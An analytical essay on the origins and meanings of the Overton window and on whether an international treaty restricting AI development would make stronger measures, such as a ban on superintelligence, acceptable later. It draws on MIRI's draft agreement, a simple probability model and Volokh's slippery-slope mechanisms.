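# The Overton window and the argument that an AI treaty would make stronger measures acceptable later

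## What the Overton window is

The Overton window is the range of policies that politicians can back at a given time without undue risk of losing public support. Joseph Overton, senior vice president of the Mackinac Center for Public Policy, a free-market think tank in Michigan, devised the idea in the mid-1990s. His colleagues named it after him when he died in a plane crash in 2003. The term has since spread to national politics, sports and film criticism, and arguments about artificial intelligence (AI). Some people who want AI development restricted hope that an international treaty would bring much stronger measures inside the window. That hope is hard to assess because people use the term for at least four different things, and what would have to move depends on which one they mean.

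### The Mackinac Center's account

The Center describes the Overton window as the range of policies on a given question that society widely accepts as legitimate. The possible policies run from the most government intervention to the least, and the window covers only part of that spectrum. Politicians who champion a policy outside it risk losing voters. The window can shift toward more or less intervention, and it can also widen or narrow. The Center thinks politicians rarely move the window themselves by endorsing something outside it, and calls them "more followers than they are leaders".

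Overton's own sketch shows the difference between shifting the window and widening it. *Where the 'Overton Window' Came to Life*, a 2010 article from the Center's news service, Michigan Capitol Confidential, describes a sheet of yellow legal paper with the numbers 0 to 100 down the side, and a piece of plastic with a rectangular hole in it. With the hole over 30 to 60, a politician could propose a 30 percent tax rate but not a 20 percent one. If the plastic slides so that the hole shows 20 to 50, the 20 percent rate becomes possible, but rates above 50 percent no longer are. A wider hole, from 20 to 60, would add the lower rates without excluding the higher ones.

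The sketch was for a brochure aimed at donors. According to the Mackinac Center, prospective donors wanted to know why they should fund an organisation that cannot pass laws instead of a political campaign. Overton answered that legislators choose from the policies the public will accept, and that a think tank can influence which policies those are. He called this the "window of political possibilities", and the Center began teaching it to staff of other think tanks in 1998. After Overton's death, his colleague Joseph Lehman, who became the Center's president, built a presentation around the idea and helped give it its present name. Russell (2006), by a former summer intern, was the earliest account the Center published for general readers.

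Lehman (2009) adds that social change leads to political change, which leads to policy change. Prohibition is the cautionary case, because the movement behind it was strong enough to get the law passed but too weak to keep it. For Lehman, politicians who back a policy outside the window before it has shifted are either rare leaders who can shift it alone or people heading for a very hard re-election campaign. But we can only tell which they are after the fact, when a win is read as moving the window and a loss as confirming it, so the model can't predict either outcome. Lehman seems at least partly aware of this. In The Daily Wire's *The Overton Window*, a later opinion piece, he concedes that where the edges lie is a judgment call, and that the window lends "a slight appearance of precision" to what might otherwise look like a guess.

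In the same piece, Lehman says that no single mechanism moves the window, but that every shift involves persuading people to prefer a new policy or at least to put up with it. Crises can move the window quickly, as when the COVID-19 pandemic made forced closures and travel bans acceptable within weeks. Other shifts take decades. The Mackinac Center (2025) gives the example of Candace Lightner, who founded Mothers Against Drunk Driving in 1980 after a drunk driver killed her daughter; all 50 states now have tough penalties for drunk driving. Mistakes can also move the window. The Center thinks that a massive underestimate of Medicare's costs probably helped to create that programme, and that a false belief about Iraqi weapons built support for the Iraq war.

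The Center's account has no rule that adopting one policy moves the next one along the line into the window. Lehman lists personal experience among the things that shape belief, so living under a modest law might make people more willing to accept a stricter one. But that is a separate claim, which anyone who argues that an AI treaty would make stronger measures acceptable later has to add.

### The education ladder

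The Center's standard illustration is schooling. Its ladder has sixteen rungs, which run as follows from the most government control to the least:

1. Every child attends a federally controlled school.
2. Every child attends a state-run school.
3. The law bans private schools.
4. The law bans homeschooling.
5. Children attend the nearest public school in their district.
6. Families choose among the public schools of their district.
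7. Families choose among public schools in any district.
8. The state allows charter schools, which are public but independently run.
9. The state allows online public schools.
10. Private schools operate under regulation and without public money.
11. Homeschooling is legal under regulation and without public money.
12. Vouchers or tax credits put public money into private schooling.
13. Private schools operate without regulation.
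14. Homeschooling is free of regulation.
15. Government neither runs schools nor pays for them.
16. Government has no policy on school attendance at all.

Almost no politician endorses either end of the range. In 1980s Michigan, according to Russell, a politician could propose small changes to the rules on homeschooling, and private schools were part of the status quo, but charter schools were politically unacceptable. The Mackinac Center called for them in 1988, when a family's address still determined which public school a child could attend. More than 130,000 Michigan pupils now go to one. Letting pupils attend public schools in other districts also became politically acceptable, and the Mackinac Center counted nearly 100,000 pupils doing so through the state's programme in the 2011–12 school year.

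A policy enters the window when the risk to politicians of supporting it falls. Before charter schools entered the window, a candidate who campaigned for them could expect to lose votes; afterwards, the same candidate could campaign for them and survive politically. The policy need not be good or become law. Policies can also leave the window. Russell reports that as the upper edge of the Michigan window rose, the lower edge rose too, until it became unwise for a politician to push for restrictions on the new freedoms.

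Being next on the ladder is weak evidence that a policy will be next to become acceptable. Lehman describes the window as a group of neighbouring policies, but Michigan's window had a gap in the 1980s. No politician could then seriously contemplate charter schools, though the state had long accepted regulated private schools, which are two rungs higher. I suspect this is because a state can have district, charter and private schools all at once, and the objections to each are different. Charter schools, for instance, draw on public money, while private schools on the tenth rung do not.

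It is also unclear how much of the movement the Center caused. In *How Fringe Ideas Become Policy*, a 2018 radio segment from On the Media, the journalist Laura Marsh thought it would be "kind of absurd" to credit Overton alone, given that Michigan already had influential advocates of school choice such as Betsy DeVos. The Center's account only compares the situation before and after, and the Center both wanted the change and raised money by citing its ability to bring such changes about.

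### From description to tactic

In April 2006 Joshua Treviño, a conservative blogger who worked at a free-market think tank, wrote a post recommending the window to a wider audience. He added a scale of the steps by which an idea gains legitimacy:

- unthinkable
- radical
- acceptable
- sensible
- popular
- policy

People often confuse this scale with the education ladder. The ladder orders policies by how much government they involve, while Treviño's scale orders the stages that any one policy may pass through, so each policy on the ladder has its own place on the scale at a given moment. Treviño judged that in Michigan homeschooling had become popular, tuition tax credits sensible, and vouchers acceptable, even though vouchers had recently lost badly there. He attributed these changes to a deliberate effort.

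The following month a writer on Daily Kos, a blog for Democratic activists, quoted Treviño's post at length and urged Democrats to learn from it. The writer added a new claim, that when Republicans introduce radical ideas and take the initial criticism for them, whatever used to count as radical looks moderate by comparison. Treviño's scale does not depend on this contrast effect, because an idea can move from "radical" to "sensible" when people come to agree with it, even if nobody proposes anything more extreme. Still, Treviño replied that the post had it "pretty much right", and his caveats concerned other matters, such as the difference between creating political possibilities and winning elections.

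The contrast reading became the famous one. In 2010 Glenn Beck, then a Fox News host, published a thriller based on it, in which a public relations man's scheme depends on placing a false extreme at both ends so that the middle looks reasonable. The book sold 329,000 copies in six months, according to The New Republic. By 2015 the television host Rachel Maddow was telling viewers that the way to move the window is to advocate "super-extreme positions". Some activists openly adopted this tactic. Sean McElwee, who campaigned to abolish the US immigration enforcement agency, told On the Media that he wanted members of Congress to propose abolition plus reparations for detainees, so that a bill that only reined in the agency would look like a compromise.

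Lehman rejects this reading. He said in the same programme that the window is "not a negotiating technique", and that treating it as a tool for manipulation is like saying that gravity exists for dropping pianos on people. He has also spent years correcting the belief that politicians move the window. The Week's *The Overton window explained* quotes him as saying that their business is to detect where the window is and then fit themselves to it.

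His protest is fair up to a point, but "description, not tactic" is too simple. The Center says that it uses the window to help promote its policies, and it has trained other think tanks in how to shift it. The New Republic attributes to Overton himself the view that arguing for a currently unthinkable idea works better than asking for small changes to an accepted one. There is little evidence of what Overton intended, since he published nothing on the idea and most of what is known about his intentions comes through Lehman.

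Matthew Yglesias makes what seems to me the more useful distinction in Slow Boring's *The myth of the Overton Window*. In Overton's version, advocates argue for an unpopular policy because they want it enacted, and they succeed by convincing people that it is good. In what Yglesias calls the mutant version, they argue for an extreme policy to make a different one look moderate, and whether the extreme policy makes sense no longer matters. He thinks there is no evidence for the mutant version, but his political anecdotes are not enough to support that claim, and researchers have since run experiments on the question. The distinction holds whatever the experiments show, because the two versions recommend different behaviour. An advocate who learns that a proposal is a bad idea should drop it under Overton's version, but has no reason to under the mutant version.

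### Four meanings of the term

Even people who agree that the window describes something disagree about what it describes.

Many journalists use "Overton window" to mean the range of what may be said. The Christian Science Monitor's *How Trump and Sanders broke the Overton window* (2016) defines it as "the acceptable range of public discourse". This meaning is close to an older idea. In a 1986 book on press coverage of the Vietnam War, the historian Daniel Hallin divided political subjects into a sphere of consensus, where reporters assume that everyone agrees; a sphere of legitimate controversy, where they feel bound to be neutral; and a sphere of deviance, which they feel free to ignore or ridicule.

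The window can also mean what the public supports, or at least tolerates. Lehman uses the term this way when he writes that the limits of what people will accept are the top and bottom of the window.

A third meaning is what politicians believe the public supports. The Center uses this meaning without distinguishing it from the others when it writes that politicians are bound by what is popular, "or at least their sense of it". The internet scholar Clay Shirky, quoted in The Christian Science Monitor, said that in practice the window limits what politicians will express, not public opinion as people had imagined, and that the public wants more than politicians are willing to discuss.

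Finally, people use the term for what can be enacted. The Center's 2025 explanation refers to the ideas that politicians can "feasibly enact", and what is feasible depends on legislative majorities, vetoes and courts as well as voters.

Medicare for All, Senator Bernie Sanders's plan for a single public health insurer, shows that a policy can be acceptable to propose without becoming law. Pulse Uganda's *How the politically unthinkable can become mainstream*, a reprint of a 2019 New York Times article, reports that the plan had become a mainstream position among the Democrats running for president. In one poll it cites, 53 percent of Americans said they would vote for a candidate who backed the plan. Sanders's 2017 bill had 16 co-sponsors in the Senate, up from none in 2013, but Congress had not passed it. The figures don't show whether most senators doubted that the public support was real,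 expected it to fade once the debate turned to taxes, or just disliked the plan. Support also differed by party, with only 37 percent of Republicans saying they would vote for such a candidate. The New Republic had argued in 2016 that each party's base now has its own window and that the country as a whole has none.

The definition at the head of this section involves both public support and politicians' beliefs about it. Politicians face a real risk from voters, but they have to act on an estimate of that risk, and the estimate can be wrong. The range of policies they are willing to back can therefore change without any voter changing their mind. A convincing poll would be enough if it showed legislators that a measure they had thought politically risky was already popular.

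## The argument that an AI treaty would open the way to stronger measures

In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all mental work, would kill everyone if developers built it with anything like today's methods, and they call for an international treaty to ban its development. The next month a reader of LessWrong, a forum where many members worry about AI, defended such a treaty by arguing that it would move the Overton window.

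The defence came in the comments on *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review*, which was written by a user called dvd with a background in academic social science and national security. The book had made dvd more worried about human extinction, but its remedy seemed far too weak for the threat. Ending the book with a plea for a treaty, dvd wrote, was like warning that drug cartels were about to fight a war on your street and then asking for "a stern resolution from the homeowner's association". The reviewer also likened the book's optimism to the Kellogg-Briand Pact, which outlawed war in the 1920s, and complained that the book never mentions the Baruch Plan, a failed proposal to put atomic energy under international control.

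A commenter asked whether dvd could offer an alternative that would stop everyone from building superintelligence. dvd answered, "No, I can't," but listed measures that dvd thought would at least match the size of the threat. One was a world government that bans AI. Another was to confine everyone who knows how to build AI in "some kind of tech-free monastery" and hunt down those who refuse. dvd argued that if such measures risked a nuclear war with China, the world would have to accept that risk. dvd doubted that any of this would work, but thought it could.

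Another reader replied that a treaty would shift the window, "making more extreme measures more palatable in the future", whereas dvd's measures were so far outside it that they brought nobody closer to a solution. The two-sentence comment gives no mechanism or example, and nobody replied to it directly. Other commenters defended the treaty on other grounds. One pointed out that states have violated the treaties on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, yet few people would say those treaties did no good. Another thought the task was much smaller than creating a world government, since a few great powers could agree to bomb any data centre they could not monitor.

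dvd asked whether a treaty would stop superintelligence. The commenter who brought up the Overton window instead defended the treaty for what it would make possible later, which would matter even if the treaty itself were too weak. But the commenter didn't specify the "more extreme measures". If they are the ones on dvd's list, many supporters of a treaty would count making them acceptable as a reason against it. A ban on superintelligence or a strict compute cap (a legal limit on the computing power that may be used to train an AI system) would be a more sensible goal, but the treaty under discussion already contains both.

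### Whether a treaty is a moderate request

MIRI put a first version on the book's website as *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. Its technical governance team revised the text in November 2025, when Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, proposed a coalition led by the United States and China. Its main terms are these:

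- Nobody may train an AI system with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that make up a training run. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs need neither.
- Governments locate existing AI chips, track new ones and inspect how their owners use them. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must keep it in a monitored facility.
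- States prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify. They check compliance through intelligence gathering, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers.
- Members deny AI chips and chipmaking equipment to states outside the agreement. They can respond to a project that threatens to build superintelligence with diplomacy, then sanctions and, as a last resort, narrowly targeted airstrikes.

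The halt could last for decades, though people could keep using existing AI systems. A state that wanted to leave would have to give twelve months' notice and give up or disable its large chip clusters. The other states could still use force against it if it then worked towards superintelligence.

The plan is far from moderate by the standards of 2025 policy. Two freely downloadable models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, had already taken more computing power to train than the ceiling allows. Scher and colleagues put them at about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that the largest training runs of the time used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 500 times the ceiling. MIRI's team accepts that parts of the plan "might seem extreme", and that the plan would forgo useful AI capabilities, give up the American lead and create some openings for authoritarian abuse.

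The agreement looks moderate only beside something harsher, such as dvd's list. Another harsher option, which the team considered but did not adopt, is to decommission existing AI chips and the supply chain that makes them. Under that option, a government that wanted to break the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild the necessary infrastructure, giving others much longer to intervene.

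Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, had already drafted a treaty with the same limit of 10²⁴ FLOP and regulation of anything above 10²¹. The earlier draft is stricter in one respect, because it would prohibit states from allowing even the possession or use of systems above the limit. The parties would review the limits at least once a year, and Miotti expects the limits to come down as better algorithms make AI systems more powerful. But lowering them for this reason would not make the treaty stronger. If developers can build the same system with a third of the computation, cutting the limit by the same proportion only keeps the rule as strict as it was.

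To leave room for stronger measures later, a treaty would have to look more like the one *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes. Developers using more than a set amount of computing power would face audits of their models, information security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes could order a pause if it judged the risks unacceptable. Nothing would be banned at the outset because of its size alone. Someone who wanted a ban could reasonably see this treaty as a first step, but it is hard to see MIRI's agreement that way.

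MIRI does not seem to have intended its treaty as a moderate opening request. Someone who joined some of the discussions but did not work at MIRI has described how it chose the word. Advisers with political experience said that "agreement" would win support more easily but would also suggest something states could back out of, and that "treaty" was probably closer to what MIRI wanted. MIRI chose "treaty" because it wanted to state what it thinks survival requires, rather than the nearest option that politicians already accept. It hoped that this would let people discuss the full measure and make whatever governments signed more likely to matter, and it left others to look for the best compromise. The November version did switch to "agreement", a change that MIRI's team called mostly rhetorical.

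MIRI's approach is nearly the reverse of the commenter's. MIRI asks for the stronger measure because it wants that measure, which Yglesias considers the original use of the Overton window. In a note to the website draft, MIRI rejects smaller first steps that let AI research continue, because it thinks the situation is already out of hand and may not become clearer before it is too late.

Even so, the stepping-stone idea has a place in the November report. An appendix sets out how governments might work up to the full agreement:

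- The United States and China begin with a joint declaration, which includes a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and start to track chips.
- They open secure channels between officials, exchange confidential reports on their most consequential AI systems every year, and give each other notice of very large training runs.
- Only after that do they turn voluntary openness into binding commitments and verified limits.

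Scher and colleagues call this a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation. They describe governments taking larger steps "as political will increases", and elsewhere they expect that will to come from leaders learning how large the danger is. On that account, the early steps prepare the means for larger ones, but learning about the danger is what changes people's minds. The commenter's argument depends on the early steps themselves changing what people will accept.

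### The premises

With a milder treaty as the first request, the argument has five premises:

1. The world needs a stronger measure, such as a ban on superintelligence or a strict compute cap.
2. Its supporters cannot win that measure now.
3. They can propose a treaty now, or even win one.
4. Doing so raises the chance of winning the stronger measure later.
5. Enough time remains for the later step.

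People who want a ban usually justify it by the size of the possible loss. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10 percent, and argue that no government would tolerate such a risk from, say, a nuclear plant. The main objection is that strict controls have definite drawbacks, while the danger remains disputed. dvd finished the book unsure about extinction, but said in the comments that a pause button with no side effects would be an easy choice. Real controls do have side effects, because AI chips serve a huge range of ordinary purposes and whoever supervises them gains power over much more than dangerous research. MIRI's team replies that superintelligence could concentrate power even further, in the hands of perhaps one to ten people. A reader can also accept the danger and still think that audits and a power to pause would be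 enough, in which case the treaty is the goal and its effect on the Overton window doesn't matter.

MIRI agrees that a ban is out of reach today. Its team judged in 2025 that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to halt AI development. But it doesn't follow that an intermediate treaty would help. If leaders refuse because they don't believe in the danger, campaigners could work on convincing them, and a serious accident might convince them faster. Voters may also be more willing than politicians to support limits. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) finds public support for limits plausible in the United States and Britain, though there is little data for most countries. In a conference version of their paper, Scher and colleagues point to a late 2025 statement in which tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures,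 called for a prohibition on superintelligence. If politicians have underestimated support for a ban, good evidence of that support might persuade them without any treaty.

Anyone can propose an AI treaty, and Miotti's draft shows that people were doing so by 2023. Getting one adopted is harder, because many of the obstacles to a ban also stand in the way of a treaty. The United States and China would both have to agree, and each would want proof that the other was not cheating. The commenter dismissed dvd's measures as bad solutions because they lie outside the Overton window, but MIRI's own agreement fails the same test, since MIRI says that the political will for it does not exist. A milder treaty would have better prospects, but the easiest way for negotiators to make a treaty acceptable is to remove parts such as inspections and a register of chips, which would have prepared the way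 for stronger measures.

Proposing a treaty and adopting one would also affect the window in different ways. A proposal gives journalists something to report and legislators something to endorse, so it can widen the range of what people discuss even if no government signs it. But if it fails badly, politicians may conclude that the whole subject loses votes. An adopted treaty creates inspectors, legal definitions and records of where the chips are, all of which governments could reuse for a stricter rule. However, the public may come to believe that governments have dealt with the problem. The commenter wrote only of "an AI treaty", which could mean either, and we can learn little about one from evidence about the other.

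The argument depends on the claim that a treaty would make stronger measures more likely, which the commenter did not support. Some supporters of a shutdown argue that once governments have brought the AI race under close international supervision, they would need only two or three more steps to halt it, and those steps would no longer look outlandish. One objection is the substitution effect, in which the smaller measure uses up the demand for the larger one. Another is that treaties can loosen. According to Finke, who studies how limits on AI might end, most people who propose them expect them to end at some point. In his model, the parties raise the compute limit in stages as they meet agreed conditions, and a high enough limit amounts to no treaty. He expects companies with money at stake to work hard to meet the conditions, whether or not the danger has passed.

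A treaty's amendment rules also affect whether it can be strengthened later. Under MIRI's agreement, a technical body could adjust the limits on training fairly quickly, subject to a veto by the council that governs the agreement. Any fundamental change would need consensus on that council, whose first members are the United States and China. MIRI's team wants this rule so that a government under short-term pressure can't weaken the agreement. But either country could also use it to block a fundamental strengthening, and a milder treaty with the same rule could lock in its mild terms. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, has run a more general warning that a badly made international agreement can undermine its own goals.

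The remaining problem is time, because MIRI's figures suggest that a compute cap would become less effective with delay. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls to a third every year. After five years of this, a developer who stayed under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP could build what would have taken about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the start. A single invention can also bring about two years of such progress at once. In the same research, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, accounts for a 7.2-fold saving. Meanwhile, more chips spread to more places, and governments may build secret data centres. A compute cap that would be strict enough today would therefore be too loose later, so the stronger measure would have to become stricter the longer it was delayed.

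How much of this applies depends on what the first treaty does. A treaty that only required governments to exchange information would not slow AI development. A treaty with real limits on training would slow it, which would allow some of the time needed for stronger measures to become acceptable, but it would be harder to achieve.

### When the argument holds

Suppose that a group of campaigners can ask for a treaty first or ask for the stronger measure directly. Call the chance that governments adopt the treaty *p*. If they adopt it, the chance that the stronger measure follows is *a*. If they refuse, the chance that the stronger measure comes about anyway is *b*. Asking for the stronger measure directly succeeds with probability *q*. Asking for the treaty first gives the better chance of eventually getting the stronger measure if

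*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *q*

The left side adds the probabilities of the two ways to reach the stronger measure, with the treaty adopted or with it refused. Nobody has measured any of these probabilities for AI, so the numbers below only illustrate how the condition works. In every row, *q* is 0.05.

| Situation | *p* | *a* | *b* | Left side | Holds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption builds support for more | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.088 | Yes |
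| Adoption satisfies the demand | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.037 | No |
| The treaty is almost unwinnable | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.043 | No |
| Almost unwinnable, but the attempt helps | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.063 | Yes |

In the first row, an adopted treaty contributes 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 and a refused one 0.7 × 0.04 = 0.028, for a total of 0.088. The direct request succeeds only 5 percent of the time, so the treaty offers the better chance. The second row lowers only *a*, from 0.2 to 0.03, and the total drops to 0.037. With the other numbers fixed, the argument holds only if *a* is above roughly 0.073. Campaigners therefore need to believe that a treaty would make a ban noticeably more likely than it would be without one, even if the ban remained unlikely.

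The left side is a weighted average of *a* and *b*, so it can exceed *q* only if at least one of them does. If the stronger measure would be less likely after either adopting a treaty or failing to get one than after a direct request, the argument fails however likely the treaty is to be adopted. In the second row, adopting the treaty makes a ban less likely than refusing it would.

In the third row, the first request is as demanding as MIRI's. Adoption might make later measures much more likely, but it is so unlikely that the total stays below 0.05. The fourth row keeps the same low chance of adoption but assumes that the failed campaign itself makes people more willing to accept a ban, which raises *b* to 0.06. When a treaty has almost no chance of adoption, the condition depends almost entirely on whether *b* is greater than *q*. The argument is then that merely proposing a treaty helps,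 and evidence about what happens after states ratify treaties has almost no bearing on that.

A milder treaty should raise *p*, since governments give up less by signing. But it may lower *a*, because it builds less of the machinery that a ban would need and may still leave the public feeling that someone has taken charge. The best first request, if there is one, is a treaty mild enough to win but strong enough to lead to further measures.

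The condition also treats the two requests as alternatives. In practice, one organisation can ask for a ban while another negotiates for audits, roughly the division of labour MIRI is said to have had in mind. Each request may change the other's chances of success. Asking for a treaty purely as a tactic also raises a question of honesty, however likely the tactic is to work.

Two larger omissions could reverse the answer. The first is that the condition gives a later ban the same value as an immediate one. Delay could reduce the benefit, because superintelligence may arrive first or the rules may become harder to enforce. In the first row, the treaty route is ahead by 0.088 to 0.05, so it stays ahead only if a later ban is worth at least 57 percent as much as an immediate one. Someone who expects superintelligence within a few years could accept every number in that row and still prefer to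 ask for the ban directly.

The condition also assigns the treaty no value of its own. The argument fails in the second row, but if an adopted treaty achieved just 5 percent of what the stronger measure would, even with nothing following it, the treaty route would be better than the direct request, provided that delay does no harm. Campaigners who think a treaty would do even this much good could support it without any theory about the Overton window. For someone who agrees with dvd that a treaty would do nothing by itself, its only value is in making something stronger more likely.

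## How accepting a smaller measure could make a larger one acceptable

The commenter who defended an AI treaty as a way to move the Overton window didn't explain how it would do so. Two decades earlier, the law professor Eugene Volokh had catalogued several mechanisms in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), for readers who want to prevent the later step. He uses "slippery slope" for any case in which decision A, which a person might like, materially raises the chance that other people will bring about decision B, which that person opposes. Someone who wants B can use the same catalogue to understand the stepping-stone effect.

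On this definition, a slope exists if enough voters, legislators or judges will fail to stop at A, even if a principled line separates it from B. Volokh concedes that slopes are unlikely when people are fully informed, have settled opinions and always prefer an option closer to their favourite. Under those conditions, a ban on superintelligence that is unpopular today will probably stay unpopular with or without a treaty. Many of his mechanisms work because one of these conditions fails, but a first measure can also change the make-up of the electorate without changing anyone's opinions.

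His running example is the fear that gun registration will lead to confiscation. He describes six ways this might happen but finds only two fairly plausible: the government would know where the guns are, and police might have legal grounds to search for them. Anyone making this kind of argument therefore has to show that a mechanism fits the particular case, not just that it could exist. Some mechanisms fit an AI treaty much better than others.

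### Making the next step cheaper

Volokh uses street cameras to illustrate the effect of cost. A town can have no cameras, limited cameras (tapes soon erased, no face recognition) or full surveillance (archives and face recognition). He assumes any change needs 55 percent of the vote and divides the voters as follows.

| Voters' view | Share | None to limited | Limited to full | None to full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
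| As little surveillance as possible | 26% | No | No | No |
| Cameras cost too much, but if the town has them it should use them fully | 18% | No | Yes | No |
| Limited surveillance and no more | 14% | Yes | No | No |
| Full surveillance | 42% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Total in favour | | 56% | 60% | 42% |

Full surveillance fails if someone proposes it at the outset, but passes if the town buys the cameras first, because the 18 percent who objected to the expense no longer have a reason to oppose it. This happens without anyone changing their mind about surveillance. The voters who wanted limited cameras end up with the outcome they like least, which their own votes made possible.

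An AI treaty could work in the same way. Suppose it only requires governments to register large clusters of AI chips and admit inspectors. Without the treaty, a government that wanted to enforce a compute cap would have to find the chips, work out how to check what they had been used for and obtain the right to enter the buildings. With the treaty, inspectors would already be doing much of this, and a cap would mostly add a limit for them to check against. Officials who had thought a cap unworkable could then support it without becoming any more worried about AI.

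Volokh suggests asking what information, tools, experience and legal power a measure would give the government. Experience could matter a great deal for AI, because no international body has ever inspected data centres to verify an AI treaty. A few years of competent inspections might persuade sceptics that a cap could work, while a publicised failure would persuade them that it couldn't. A less obvious effect is that requiring states to declare their chips would make an undeclared cluster a violation in itself, so inspectors would not need to prove what anyone trained on it.

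Cheaper enforcement helps only if the cost of enforcement is holding a government back. If the American and Chinese governments are not worried enough, as MIRI's team judged, cheaper inspections will not change that. Inspectors also would not reduce the largest drawback of a strict cap, losing whatever the forbidden systems would have done. The voting rule matters too. In the camera example, a swing group of 18 percent is enough, whereas a fundamental change to MIRI's agreement would need the consent of both the United States and China.

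There is little historical evidence for this mechanism. Volokh notes that gun confiscation followed registration in England, New York City and Australia, but admits that nobody can be sure registration helped to cause it. These examples also don't show how often confiscation follows registration, because they include only places where it did.

### When the halfway point is the worst option

The 18 percent in the camera example prefer both extremes to the compromise, which Volokh calls having multi-peaked preferences. Cost is only one reason for such preferences. For example, some people think a drug should be legal but would rather see a ban strictly enforced than openly flouted. In Volokh's marijuana example, a strict ban gets 50 percent support and fails if it is proposed first. A weakly enforced ban gets 60 percent. Once that ban is in place, strict enforcement also gets 60 percent, including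 some people who never wanted a ban.

States could easily find themselves in this position over AI. A government that obeys a treaty while its rival secretly cheats is worse off than it would be with no treaty or with one enforced by inspectors. A compute cap without inspections might therefore lead governments to want inspections, even if they had no enthusiasm for the cap. Volokh also describes supporters of a law presenting an extension of it as closing a loophole, and a compute cap would have plenty of loopholes, such as splitting one large training run into several smaller ones.

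But the same government can instead leave the treaty. In the marijuana example, the return to legality fails because it too gets only 50 percent, whereas a state that wants to withdraw from a treaty usually needs nobody else's vote. An unenforced treaty is unstable, and whether it becomes stricter or collapses depends on which is easier for the states that feel cheated.

### Changing opinions, and beliefs about other people's opinions

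People short of time can also treat the existence of a law as a sign that the reasons for it are sound, which Volokh calls the is-ought heuristic. For example, someone who knows nothing about peyote may reason that Congress probably consulted experts before banning it, and conclude that it is dangerous. Volokh conjectures that the heuristic has the most influence where people have no strong views, are more pragmatic than ideological, trust the institution that made the rule and find the subject complicated. Superintelligence fits the last condition very well. Trust is more doubtful, since many voters distrust international agreements.

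People would draw different conclusions from the treaty depending on why they think it was adopted. A ban on large training runs suggests that such runs are dangerous. A treaty that only requires governments to exchange reports could suggest that reporting is enough to manage the danger, or that the real problem is rivalry between the United States and China. People may also remember a different reason from the one the negotiators gave. In 1979 the US Supreme Court allowed police to collect the numbers dialled from a telephone without a warrant, partly because callers knew that telephone companies recorded them. Volokh found that when Congress debated similar tracking of internet use in 2001, both sides argued from the ruling, but almost nobody recalled that part of its reasoning.

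The best direct measurements suggest that an authoritative decision changes what people think others believe more readily than what they believe themselves. Tankard and Paluck (2017), in *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage*, surveyed 1,063 people in five waves around the court's June 2015 ruling in favour of same-sex marriage. After the ruling, respondents perceived more public support for same-sex marriage, but their own attitudes did not change. Princeton University's *Supreme Court Rulings Can Signal a Shift in Societal Norms* (2017) adds that this held regardless of political ideology.

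Behavioral Scientist's *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans’ Views Toward Abortion Change?* says the jump in perceived support for same-sex marriage was twice the rise in personal support over the previous 15 years. That is hard to reconcile with Pew Research Center polls, in which personal support rose from 35 percent in 2001 to 55 percent in 2015, unless the two figures use different scales. One possible reason for the jump, according to the article, is that people trusted the court and believed it understood where public opinion was heading.

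This finding helps the treaty argument, since politicians who took a treaty as a sign that voters wanted AI restricted might back stronger measures. But Tankard and Paluck surveyed members of the public, not politicians, and asked how much support there was for what the court had just decided. The treaty argument depends on people inferring support for something stronger than what governments have just adopted.

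Adopting a measure can also make people think the public is less supportive of it. After the Supreme Court removed the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, Americans believed that public support for abortion was higher than they had thought before, probably because the news heavily covered the ruling's opponents. Their personal opinions on abortion did not follow the ruling. An AI treaty signed amid loud protest might likewise convince politicians that restricting AI loses votes.

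Over longer periods, attitudes may follow the law. A study of American states found that anti-gay bias fell at roughly double its previous rate after a state legalised same-sex marriage, according to McGill Reporter's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in the U.S*. In the 15 states that had not legalised it themselves, bias rose just after the Supreme Court legalised it nationwide. Opinion was presumably already moving in the states that acted for themselves, so legalisation may explain only part of the fall. Still, the contrast suggests that a treaty may not win over a country whose government joined under pressure.

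People may also hold a view already and keep quiet about it. Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin (2020), in *From Extreme to Mainstream*, studied this with xenophobic opinions around the 2016 US presidential election. They offered participants the chance to have money donated to an anti-immigration organisation. Those who expected a surveyor to see their choice accepted significantly less often than those who expected it to stay anonymous. The gap disappeared when Bursztyn and colleagues led participants to think Donald Trump was more popular, and it was also gone after he won.

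The researchers then used dictator games, in which one person decides how to divide a sum of money with another, to test how people react to someone whose view they dislike. Participants judged that person less harshly for expressing the view publicly if most people around them held it. When the view was private, its local popularity made no such difference. The online experiment had 1,600 participants, according to the American Economic Association's *Mainstreaming the extreme* (2020).

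A treaty could have the same effect on officials who already favour a ban on superintelligence but think that saying so would damage their careers. This would be a real shift in the window. But it depends on there being many such officials, and it may not require a treaty, since information about popularity was enough in the experiments.

### Making the next step look small

Most people pay little attention to small changes in the law. Volokh's example is a ban on .50-calibre rifles, which few people own. A voter with no strong opinion tends to defer to politicians or newspapers they trust, and may see anyone who fights the proposal as an extremist. Journalists also prefer to cover something new rather than the sixth step in a series. A series of small steps can therefore meet less resistance than one large change with the same result. Volokh says only that this can happen, because the small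 steps could also provoke more opposition in total than the single large change.

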